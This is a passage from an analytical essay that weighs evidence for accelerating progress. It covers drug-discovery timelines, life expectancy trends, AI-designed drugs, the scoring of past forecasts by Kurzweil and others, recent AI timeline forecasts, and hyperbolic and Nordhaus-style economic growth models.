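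Pfizer and BioNTech still ran a trial with more than 43,000 participants. The virus was spreading so quickly that the trial produced a clear result within months, with 162 people falling ill in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have taken about ten times as long to record as many cases. Developers also overlapped stages that normally follow one another, and governments paid for doses before knowing whether the vaccines worked. The mRNA technology was much older, and Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had published a key step in 2005.

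CRISPR, a method for cutting DNA at a chosen place, is another common example. Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues described it as a programmable tool in 2012. In late 2023 Britain and then the United States approved Casgevy, which uses CRISPR to treat sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder. In the main trial, 29 of the 31 patients with enough follow-up went at least a year without a severe pain crisis.

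Eleven years from a laboratory method to an effective treatment is impressive, but earlier methods were about as fast:

| Method | Key result | First US approval or authorisation | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Human insulin, 1982 | 9 |
| Monoclonal antibodies | 1975 | Muromonab, for transplant rejection, 1986 | 11 |
| RNA interference | 1998 | Patisiran, for a rare nerve disease, 2018 | 20 |
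| Modified mRNA | 2005 | Covid vaccine, 2020 | 15 |
| CRISPR | 2012 | Casgevy, 2023 | 11 |

The starting dates are debatable, and the table includes only methods that succeeded. Still, it shows no sign that the time from method to medicine is getting shorter.

A personalised treatment first given in 2025 took about six months to develop, less time than any of these. KJ Muldoon was born in 2024 without a working version of an enzyme that the liver needs to remove ammonia, which can damage the brain or kill. A team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia and the University of Pennsylvania designed a gene editor to correct his mutation, tested it in cells and animals, and gave him the first dose in February 2025. When the team published the case in May, KJ had received three doses, could eat more protein and needed less medicine.

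This is strong evidence for the platform argument, because the team could reuse much of the method for another patient by changing the part that finds the mutation. However, KJ is one patient, with no untreated twin for comparison, and his doctors did not take a liver sample to see how many cells they had corrected. His disease was also unusually suitable, because it had a single known cause in an organ that the treatment could easily reach. Heart disease and dementia seldom have such a clear target. If other children with different mutations soon receive similar treatments and do well, the case will look like the start of a trend.

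### Life expectancy

Life expectancy is also affected by things that drug counts leave out, such as surgery, vaccines, clean water and smoking. It rose by about 30 years in rich countries during the twentieth century. In *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), the public health researcher S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues asked whether the rise was continuing.

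The study used national death records from 1990 to 2019 for eight countries with very long-lived populations (Australia, France, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland), plus Hong Kong and the United States. It compared gains in life expectancy over time and calculated how far death rates would have to fall to produce further gains. Life expectancy rose by an average of 6.5 years, or about 2.2 years per decade, but the pace slowed to below 2 years per decade in most of the ten places by the end of the period. The data stop before the covid pandemic, so the pandemic cannot explain the slowdown.

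Olshansky and colleagues defined radical life extension as a gain in life expectancy of 3 years per decade and considered it implausible this century unless medicine can slow ageing itself. They also thought no more than about 15 percent of women and 5 percent of men would live to 100.

Believers have a good reply to the use of life expectancy as evidence, because even exponential medical progress would produce only a straight line. Among adults, the risk of dying doubles with roughly every eight years of age:

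death rate at age a = A · exp(ba), with b ≈ 0.087

Halving the death rate at every age gives each person the risk of someone eight years younger, which adds about eight years of life. Halving it again adds about eight more. If death rates fall by a constant percentage each year, life expectancy rises by a constant number of years per decade, so a steady rise of 2 or 3 years per decade would be compatible with exponential progress.

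The slowdown is harder for them to explain. By the same formula, death rates must fall by about 2.6 percent a year to add 3 years per decade through better adult survival, and by about 1.7 percent a year to add 2. Death rates are therefore falling more slowly than before. For life expectancy to rise by one year every year, they would have to fall by more than 8 percent a year, about five times the recent pace. Part of the slowdown was unavoidable, because much of the twentieth century's gain came from saving children, and child deaths are now rare in these countries.

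Earlier predictions of a limit give reason for caution. Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel showed in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002) that women's life expectancy in the world's leading country had risen by almost three months a year for 160 years, repeatedly passing the ceilings that experts had proposed. Olshansky had proposed one himself. In 1990 he and two colleagues thought that life expectancy was unlikely to exceed 85 without a major breakthrough, and Japanese women passed that age about twelve years later. (Japan's average for both sexes was still slightly below 85 in 2019.)

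Other critics point out that past death rates cannot show what a treatment for ageing would do. The biologist Steven Austad expects such treatments, and in 2000 he bet Olshansky that someone then alive would reach 150. The 2024 paper doesn't rule this out, because its conclusion applies only if ageing continues at its present speed. But it does show that no such treatment had affected national death rates by 2019.

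### Drugs designed with AI

AI could change these trends if it produces drugs that are more likely to work. Jayatunga and colleagues made an early count of trial results in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety in a small group, 21 had succeeded. Of ten that had completed phase 2, which looks for signs of a benefit in patients, four had.

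The 88 percent success rate in phase 1 is well above the industry's usual level, but the 40 percent in phase 2 is about normal. This suggests that AI is better at designing safe molecules than at choosing which biological process to target. But the phase 2 figure comes from only ten drugs, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent. If ordinary drugs pass phase 1 about half the time and success rates in later phases stay the same, the better phase 1 rate would raise overall success from 10 to about 17 percent. That would be valuable, but phase 1 success cannot rise much further.

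Rentosertib is a more ambitious test of AI, because the company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target as well as to design the molecule. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. In a phase 2a trial reported in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for twelve weeks.

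The main goal was to test safety. Side effects occurred in 72 to 83 percent of patients on the drug and 71 percent of those on placebo, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The volume of air patients could forcefully breathe out rose by 98 millilitres in the 18 who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo.

An improvement in a disease that normally gets worse is encouraging. But the difference between the two groups could be anywhere from about 10 millilitres in favour of placebo to 250 in favour of the drug, according to a rough calculation from the published margins of error. The trial was also short for a disease that develops over years. A larger and longer trial could easily confirm the benefit or find none.

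Zasocitinib has progressed further. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as "designed with AI" and reports that it completely cleared the skin of over 35 percent of patients, more than 2.5 times the share on Sotyktu. Both drugs block the same protein, TYK2, so computation helped produce a better molecule for a target the industry already knew. Icotyde, an approved pill that works differently, cleared the skin of up to 32 percent of patients in its own trials, according to Fierce Biotech.

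Neither rentosertib nor zasocitinib was among the 57 drugs that the FDA had approved by 24 November 2026. Takeda expects a decision on zasocitinib in the first quarter of 2027. Whether any AI-designed drug has reached the market depends on the definition of "AI-designed". In September the FDA approved lirafugratinib for a bile duct cancer. Relay Therapeutics discovered the drug with the help of long computer simulations of how its target protein moves. Companies often use "AI" for both this kind of simulation and the generative AI behind rentosertib, although the methods differ.

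Scannell thinks AI is useful but expects it to have only a modest effect on the whole industry in the near term. He argues that chemistry has been getting easier for decades, while good data about disease remain scarce and slow to collect. He told Lubroth that if the biological models are poor, AI that learns from their results will only produce wrong answers faster. He is more hopeful about companies that begin with data from patients or realistic human tissue and then use AI to learn more from those data. The phase 2 results so far fit his view, but they come from the first generation of AI drugs.

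### Who discovered the enzyme?

AI may also contribute earlier, by making discoveries in basic biology. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then published *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, in which a group in Copenhagen said it had already studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

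Both accounts may be accurate, since "helped discover" is consistent with years of human work. The disagreement matters because the time Claude saved depends on what it added. It may have saved some weeks of analysis at the end of a four-year project if the Copenhagen findings contained the central idea, or much more if it recognised something the group had missed. A fair test would give an AI and a team of biologists the same unpublished data and record what each finds and how long it takes.

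### Fifty years of biology in five

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That period would begin only with the arrival of what he calls powerful AI, which would be more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and could run as millions of copies. He would not expect present drug statistics to show the effect yet, so they cannot refute his prediction.

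Amodei argues that much of biology's progress comes from a small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. Small groups of talented people often made these discoveries, and many could have come earlier. Biologists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR for years before anyone turned it into a tool. Millions of expert AIs might make such discoveries ten times as often.

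He does not expect unlimited intelligence to produce unlimited speed, and he lists five things that would hold it back:

- experiments, cells and animals that run at their own pace
- missing data
- systems that are too complex or chaotic to predict
- laws, habits and other human constraints
- the laws of physics.

Because of these limits, he predicts a roughly tenfold acceleration instead of a hundredfold one. He also thinks AI could gradually work around some of the limits, for instance by designing better experiments.

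He replies that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The psoriasis figures support him, since a large benefit shows up in a small group. The covid vaccines show that regulators can act quickly when the benefit is clear and the need is urgent. But neither example removes the need to look for rare or delayed harms. That would be especially hard for a treatment for ageing, because healthy people might take it for decades and even a small risk would matter.

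The strength of the objection depends on whether progress comes from separate projects or from a chain of them. Given enough patients and money, researchers can run a hundred trials at once, so slow trials need not reduce the number of new treatments each year. But when one trial's results determine what to try next, the waiting times add up. Suppose fifty years of ordinary progress against Alzheimer's would take five successive ten-year rounds of drug design, trial and analysis. To fit them into ten years, researchers would have to complete each round in two. Even if AI cut the design and analysis to almost no time, they would miss that target if it took three years to see whether a treatment works.

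Reliable early signs of success would weaken this objection considerably. If a blood test could show within weeks that a drug was stopping Alzheimer's, a round might take a year. AI might help find such a test, but before relying on it, researchers would have to follow some patients for years to show that it predicts how they fare.

Scannell doubts that more intelligence alone can solve the problem, because hospitals, regulators, insurers and companies would all have to change together. He borrows a comparison with electricity from the writer David Shaywitz. American factories at first each replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after owners rebuilt the factories around smaller motors at each workstation, which took another 20 to 30 years. Even if medicine adapted to AI twice as fast, the change would take all of Amodei's decade.

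## The record of past forecasts and what experts expect now

Nobody can score Amodei's forecast for biology yet, but Kurzweil published a long list of dated predictions in 1999, and two of the dates have passed.

### How Kurzweil's predictions turned out

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil described life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Kurzweil (2010), in *How My Predictions Are Faring*, counted 147 predictions for 2009. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. By "essentially correct" he meant that the prediction would probably come true within a year or two. The first two groups together give the 86 percent success rate that his admirers often quote.

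To get a second opinion on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasts at Oxford, split them into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each as true, weakly true, undecidable, weakly false or false. He told them to give predictions until 2011 to come true, to give ambiguous wording no benefit of the doubt, and not to mark a prediction down for being obvious. Nine people supplied 531 ratings, and a separate group rated all but one of the statements through the volunteering site Youtopia. Armstrong published the results in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013).

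He repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists 12 percent as true, 12 percent as weakly true, 10 percent as undecidable, 15 percent as weakly false and 52 percent as false.

| Who judged | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% (his "correct" and "essentially correct") | 2% (another 12% "partially correct") |
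| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Most of the gap between Kurzweil's assessments and the volunteers' comes from how they read the predictions. Kurzweil had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry", and he marked this correct, citing among other things a range of jackets with up to 24 pockets for gadgets. He had also predicted that many flying weapons would be the size of small birds or smaller. He called this essentially correct, although the drone he cited as in service had a wingspan of 4.5 feet and the bird-sized drones were still in development.

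Some of Kurzweil's readings of his own predictions are fair. Most portable computers in 2009 lacked a keyboard if phones, cameras and music players count as computers, and his original text makes clear that he meant such devices. Some commenters also suspected that the volunteers didn't know how far certain technologies had spread. But the volunteers' scores are the better guide, because a prediction is only useful if people can act on it beforehand. A clothing maker who believed Kurzweil in 1999 would not have known to add more pockets for 2009.

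Even so, their percentages are less reliable than they look. The 12 percent for 2019 is a share of all ratings, not of predictions. Averaging the ratings for each prediction leaves only 3 of the 105 closest to "true" and 32 closest to "false". (Averages pull scores towards the middle, so both numbers are low.) The result also depends on how one divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer rated the first half false and the second half true, which makes the forecast 50 percent correct even though its only interesting part was wrong.

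There is also no baseline for comparison, because the volunteers did not rate anyone else's predictions from 1999. Armstrong thought that the 2009 results were good for ten-year predictions, and that most people writing in 1999 would have done much worse at predicting 2019. He may be right.

Which predictions came true matters more to the argument about a singularity than how many did. The volunteers were unanimous on only five of the 2019 predictions, all of which they judged false. These five concerned virtual reality or lifelike contact at a distance. The prediction with the best average rating was that the human underclass would continue to be an issue, followed by one that privacy would remain a major political problem despite strong encryption. Neither depends on a law of accelerating returns, although the second was far from obvious in 1999.

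### Computing and medicine

Armstrong did not publish separate scores for computing and medicine. One commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* had the impression, without counting predictions, that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. For instance, Kurzweil expected carbon nanotube chips by 2019, which did not arrive. He also expected everyday speech recognition and machine translation, which did arrive, though only in the last few years before the deadline.

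Kurzweil's errors in forecasting computing speed were often small. He expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In late 2010 the fastest machine ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM was building one of the predicted size for 2012. When speed doubles roughly every year, an eightfold shortfall amounts to a delay of about three years.

Kurzweil marked eight of his first ten health predictions correct and the other two partially correct, but most of them concern computers in medicine, such as digital patient records, remote consultations, medical imaging and surgeons training in virtual reality. In the one that mentions deaths, he predicted that bioengineered treatments would have reduced the toll from cancer, heart disease and other problems. Deaths from heart disease in the United States did fall from 259.9 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 211.0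 in 2006. He credited this largely to drugs for cholesterol and blood pressure, "some of which are early examples of bioengineering", and to better imaging. The fall alone is weak evidence that bioengineering caused it.

He also made two stronger medical claims in 2010. He said a gene therapy from a company he advised "has cured pulmonary hypertension", although it was then in human trials. Doctors still have no general cure for the disease. He also said methods for reprogramming biology would become a million times more powerful for the same cost within 20 years, which requires doubling every year. Even DNA sequencing, his best example, has not kept up. The US genome institute estimates that the price of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of about 20 between 2011 and 2022, whereas yearly doubling would have cut it by a factor of about 2,000.

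### A year of life for every year lived

Kurzweil's boldest medical prediction is "longevity escape velocity", the point at which progress adds more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy each year. In the 2001 essay, he expected medicine to reach it within ten years, by 2011. Kurzweil (2024), in *A.I. can radically lengthen your lifespan, says futurist Ray Kurzweil. Here’s how*, put it at around 2030 for "the most diligent and informed people", and on StarTalk he said 2029. In an October 2025 lecture covered in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), he said roughly 2032, again starting with people who take the most care of their health.

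The predicted date has moved 21 years later in just under 25 years, and the claim now covers only the most diligent people rather than people in general. He could still be right about 2032, but the earlier miss shows that his method can be wrong by decades in medicine.

Part of the claim can be checked now. Business Today (2026) reports his estimate that progress already adds about five months of life expectancy for every year a person lives. In the long-lived places Olshansky studied, life expectancy rose by an average of less than three months a year, and the rise was slowing.

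A single good year would not confirm the prediction. US life expectancy rose from 76.4 years in 2021 to 78.4 in 2023, which is exactly a year per year, because deaths from covid were falling. National averages would also miss a gain confined to a diligent few. A better test would choose such a group in advance and follow it. Because the risk of dying doubles with about every eight years of age, progress that gives back p years for each year lived makes the risk for people growing older double every

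8 / (1 − p) years

At the recent pace of progress, life expectancy rises by about 2.4 months a year, and a person's risk of dying doubles every ten years as they age. If life expectancy rose by five months a year, the risk would double every fourteen years. At longevity escape velocity, when life expectancy rises by a full year every year, the risk would stop rising with age.

Suppose researchers recruit 10,000 healthy 70-year-olds, of whom 100 die in the first year. Eight years later, the annual number of deaths per 10,000 survivors would be about 175 at the recent pace of progress, about 150 at Kurzweil's five months per year, and still 100 at escape velocity. A trial that began in 2032 could produce a clear result by 2040. That result would not resolve the question if Kurzweil means life expectancy that already includes cures expected later, since nobody can observe those in advance.

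Kurzweil also expects that by the end of the 2020s, biological simulators will produce some key safety and efficacy data in hours instead of the years that clinical trials take. If regulators have not accepted data from simulated patients in place of at least some clinical trial data by 2030, the 2032 date will lack one of its main supports.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala looked beyond Kurzweil and examined 257 statements about the future of AI made since 1950. Some were conditional, such as the economist Robin Hanson's claim that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. Others described plans or objections. Ninety-five gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of these dates were about 15 to 25 years after the forecast. The early forecasts that had already failed looked much like the recent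 ones.

That is a reason to distrust any forecast of "about twenty years", though not to assume it is false. A date twenty years away is close enough to interest an audience, but few people will check the forecast when the date arrives. People who expect AI in three centuries seldom publish the date, so collections of published forecasts probably lean toward early dates. But a forecast made in 2012 for 15 to 25 years ahead refers to 2027 to 2037, so the newest forecasts in the collection have yet to be tested.

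Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular explanation for such forecasts. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers expected this to become possible around the time they reached old age. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation. The writer Kevin Kelly turned these observations into the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that forecasters place the predicted event just within their own lifetimes.

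Armstrong and Sotala tested the law by comparing the date each forecaster predicted for AI with the year they estimated that forecaster would die. If the law were true, the differences would cluster around zero, but they were spread widely. Only twelve forecasts, 19 percent of those with enough information, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The law may still describe some people. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and will be 84 in 2032, his date for longevity escape velocity, so he could still be alive to benefit from it. But the test removes a common excuse for dismissing early forecasts without looking at the reasons for them.

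The study also reported no difference between the forecasts of experts and those of other people, because of a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, found the error in 2016. A column that recorded how people had arrived at their forecasts had been mistaken for one that recorded whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error.

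*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five cases in detail, including Kurzweil's 1999 book and the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave AI its name. The proposal predicted that ten carefully chosen scientists could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The people who made this prediction were among the best qualified in the world to judge, and they were wrong by about half a century.

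### Forecasters who expected too little

More recently, well-informed people have often made the opposite mistake of expecting AI to improve too slowly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The typical superforecaster gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school pupils. The typical AI expert gave it 8.6 percent. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal score.

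One unlikely event proves little, but the tournament had three other questions on AI benchmarks that had resolved by then. Across all four, the superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts had given it 24.6 percent. These aren't four independent failures, because the same improvements in AI lie behind all four outcomes. Still, the superforecasters' worse result is notable. They are skilled at starting from base rates, which usually works, but here the past was a poor guide.

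FRI, which now runs a regular panel of experts, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If so, the panel's forecast dates are probably too late, but by less than the benchmark errors alone suggest. AI has repeatedly done much better on tests with checkable answers than on work that needs judgment, so a forecaster can underestimate progress on such tests and still be about right about progress on work that needs judgment.

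The best-known forecast of rapid AI progress was too fast. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company in March 2027 and becomes far more capable than people around the end of that year. *AI 2027* predicted that AI agents would solve 85 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, in mid-2025. Anthropic's best model solved 74.5 percent that August.

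The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, graded its measurable predictions for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. A later grading raised the figure to between 70 and 90 percent. Like Kurzweil, the group was grading its own predictions, but it reported a result that counted against them.

A forecast is much closer to the truth when progress runs at 65 percent of the predicted speed than when something happens that it gave a 2 percent chance. If the whole scenario ran at 65 percent speed, automated coding would be delayed only from March 2027 to about March 2028. At 70 to 90 percent, it would arrive between June 2027 and January 2028. These estimates are crude because progress in the scenario speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. A small shortfall in 2025 matters little if that speed-up happens, but a lot if it doesn't.

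### The spread of dates in 2026

The current forecasts are for different events:

| Forecaster | When they answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (AI Futures) | April 2026 | An AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work | mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test and several other set tests | August 2028 |
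| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes a harder Turing test, exams and coding problems, and can direct a robot to assemble a model car | October 2032 |
| AI researchers (AI Impacts) | December 2024 | Unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2042 |
| Superforecasters (FRI) | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
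| Experts (FRI) | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two dates would be later if they did not assume that the AI arrives. FRI's panel gave a median chance of 80 percent that AI of this kind will arrive before 2100, and the experts' date of 2050 assumes that it will. Together, these figures imply only about a 40 percent chance (half of 80) that it will arrive by 2050, so the experts' even-odds date is later than 2050.

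Differences in definition explain only part of the spread. AI Impacts asks about every task, including physical ones, while FRI leaves out mainly physical occupations. FRI's event should therefore come first, yet its panel gives the later date, so the choice of respondents and the wording of the question must matter a great deal. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median date for machines that can do every task was 2047, but the date for every occupation becoming fully automatable was 2116. Since an occupation is largely a set of tasks, the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

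The forecasts are also moving in different directions. In AI Impacts' surveys, the date for machines that can do every task was 2060 in 2022, then 2047, then 2042. Forecasters who use their evidence well should sometimes move their dates later and sometimes earlier, so a run of earlier dates hints that researchers have been reacting too slowly, though three surveys are too few to be sure. Kokotajlo first moved his date for automated coding later, to late 2029, and then in April 2026 moved it earlier, to mid-2028.

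On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the forecast date for the first general AI system moved from 2031 in December 2024 to October 2032 in July 2026, even though AI systems were beating benchmarks during that time. The criteria help explain the delay. A system has to pass every part, and a record score in research mathematics does not help a robot assemble a model car. The mix of people who answer also changes over time. The recent delay is small compared with the earlier shift toward nearer dates, since the site's forecasters in 2020 expected such a system to be several decades away.

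None of these questions is about a singularity. If an AI company replaced all its programmers, experiments, chips or good ideas could still limit how fast it improved its models. Machines could do every job better than people while technology advanced at a fast but steady rate. Even the earliest dates in the table are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, not of whether the growth rate of progress will keep rising afterwards.

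In 2022, AI Impacts asked researchers what would follow once machines could do every task. The median answer was a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80 percent chance within thirty. Combined with a 50 percent chance of such machines by 2042, the first figure implies about a 10 percent chance that they arrive by then and a tenfold speed-up follows within two years. This is a rough lower limit for a speed-up by 2044, since machines that arrived in the 2030s would have longer to cause one. But even a tenfold speed-up would fall short of Kurzweil's law if progress then stayed at that pace.

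## Models of runaway growth and tests for a real acceleration

Some forecasts go beyond predicting human-level AI and give a date for runaway growth. One of those dates, Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed.

### The doomsday formula

Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published the date in *Science* in 1960. They had collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found a single curve that fitted them well:

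population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

As in all hyperbolic growth, the population in the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Because the exponent is close to 1, the population roughly doubles each time the number of years left before that date halves. The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, with 67 years left, and 5.5 billion for 1993, with 34 left.

Biologists often assume that crowding slows a population's growth. The three researchers argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population copes better with its environment and grows faster. They gave the date a margin of five and a half years. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, thinks they chose Friday the 13th as a joke, but the curve did fit closely, with a typical error of only about 7 percent over two thousand years.

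For decades there were even more people than the formula predicted. Umpleby called his 1987 follow-up *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. According to *End of the world in 2026?*, it fell below the curve around 2000. The formula predicted nearly 27 billion people by 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion.

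The problem had appeared much earlier in the growth rate. Roodman reports that it peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since halved. The formula's growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, so it required more than 2.1 percent by 1980 and about 14 percent by 2020. The population stayed above the curve for about two decades after its growth had become too slow, so a test for acceleration should use the growth rate rather than the level.

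*End of the world in 2026?* suggests that the formula should have included limited resources. But the trend ended because people became richer and had fewer children, not because of famine. Until then, more people had produced more ideas and more food, which supported still more people. Once birth rates fell, more food no longer led to more people. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this change cancelled the singularity, and that AI might restart the loop by turning money into researchers.

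### Infinity in 2047

Roodman fitted a similar curve to the value of everything the world produces. His series begins in 10,000 BCE with $1.6 billion (4 million people living on $400 a year each, in 1990 dollars) and ends in 2019 with $73.6 trillion. He added random shocks to the equation so that simulated histories could include setbacks such as the Black Death. Starting from 2019, the median simulation reaches infinity in 2047, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either way.

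This is very close to Kurzweil's 2045, but Roodman doesn't treat it as a forecast. The range covers random events and imprecise estimates of the equation's parameters, but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. He checked the equation by fitting it to the data up to various dates and comparing its predictions with later growth. Growth was faster than the equation predicted in the nineteenth century and has been slower than predicted since 1990.

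If the model were right, fast and slow periods would follow one another at random. These runs suggest instead that a slow period tends to continue, which would push the date later. The fitted curve also has world output reaching $500 trillion by 2037, which would require growth of about 11 percent a year from 2019. Actual growth has been roughly 3 percent.

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the article, Roodman adds that output does not become infinite in a model that includes natural resources, but explosive growth can then turn into a collapse. He concludes that the world economy tends towards instability over the long run and that the range of possible futures is wide.

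Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world output accelerated over the past 10,000 years. Falling birth rates can explain both facts, and *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains how. If ideas get harder to find, a population growing at a steady rate produces only steady economic growth. Growth accelerates only if extra output also leads to extra people, which it no longer does. The long-run record is therefore evidence that a feedback loop can accelerate growth for millennia, but growth need not accelerate again unless something replaces the link from output to population.

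### Nordhaus's model

The economist William Nordhaus (2015), who had compiled the long series on the cost of computing, asked in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* how cheap computing could cause runaway growth across the whole economy. He concluded that it depends on how easily computers can replace everything else that production needs. A bakery, for example, can use software to plan its deliveries, but it still needs flour to make bread.

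Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how far buyers switch between two inputs when the relative price changes. Suppose a firm spends equal amounts on computing and labour, and the price of computing then halves relative to wages. If the elasticity is 1, the firm uses twice as much computing per worker, so its spending remains evenly split. If it is 1.25, the firm uses 2.4 times as much, and computing takes a larger share of the budget. If it is 0.5, the firm uses only 1.4 times as much, and the share falls. The differences become large when the price keeps halving:

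| Elasticity of substitution | Computing's share of spending at the start | After one halving | After ten halvings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 41% | 3% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 50% | 54% | 85% |

In the first row, computing becomes so cheap that further improvement hardly matters, and labour holds back growth. In the last row, the economy depends more and more on its fastest-improving input. Nordhaus's growth equation shows the consequence:

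growth of output = α × (growth of capital + yearly improvement in capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1 percent. In a competitive economy it equals capital's share of income. With an elasticity above 1, α approaches 1, so the slow growth of labour stops mattering. The economy also invests part of its output in more computing capital, which improves every year, so the growth rate keeps rising.

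Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed number of workers, capital that improves by 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth went off his chart after about 70 years. By then wages were also rising extremely fast, although almost all income went to the owners of capital. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially but never becomes infinite, so output stays finite at every date. Nordhaus counts growth above 20 percent a year as a singularity.

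He uses pilots to illustrate the difference from earlier technology. If an aircraft needs one pilot instead of two, output per pilot doubles. If it needs none, the number of pilots no longer limits the number of flights. Partial automation, however impressive, still leaves output limited by the number of people available.

### Six tests

Nordhaus (2017), a revision of the paper, tested the model against US data that end in 2014 or 2015:

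| What an approaching singularity predicts | What the data showed | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | About 1, and too uncertain to place on either side | Ambiguous |
| 2. Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| 3. Capital's share of income rises | Up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, but a singularity is about 100 years away |
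| 4. Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960, then levelled off | Negative |
| 5. Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, mainly because of intellectual property | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| 6. Productivity accelerates outside the computer industry | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The sixth test addresses the claim by some people in Silicon Valley that official statistics miss most of the progress in computing. If the statistics did miss it, firms that use computers would seem to produce more and more from the same inputs, so measured productivity growth outside the computer industry would speed up.

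The first test matters most to the model, but its data are the least useful. Nordhaus found signs that information capital replaces other inputs more easily than capital in general does, although this may not have been true of computer equipment since 2000. He also sees no reason for this elasticity of substitution to stay constant. An AI that could do most jobs would raise it, so estimates made before such an AI exists can't rule out a later singularity.

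Productivity has recovered somewhat since his data ended. Figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics up to late 2025 show output per hour growing by about 2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. But that is close to the average since 1947, so the second test would still come out negative. (Output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, which Nordhaus's measure excludes.)

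Capital's share has continued to rise. In the third quarter of 2025, labour's share of output in US nonfarm business was 53.8 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which leaves about 46 percent for non-labour income. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital's share reaches about 80 percent. At his rate of increase, that would take another 72 years, so his estimate of roughly 2100 has hardly changed. Part of the rise may come from housing or measurement problems rather than computers.

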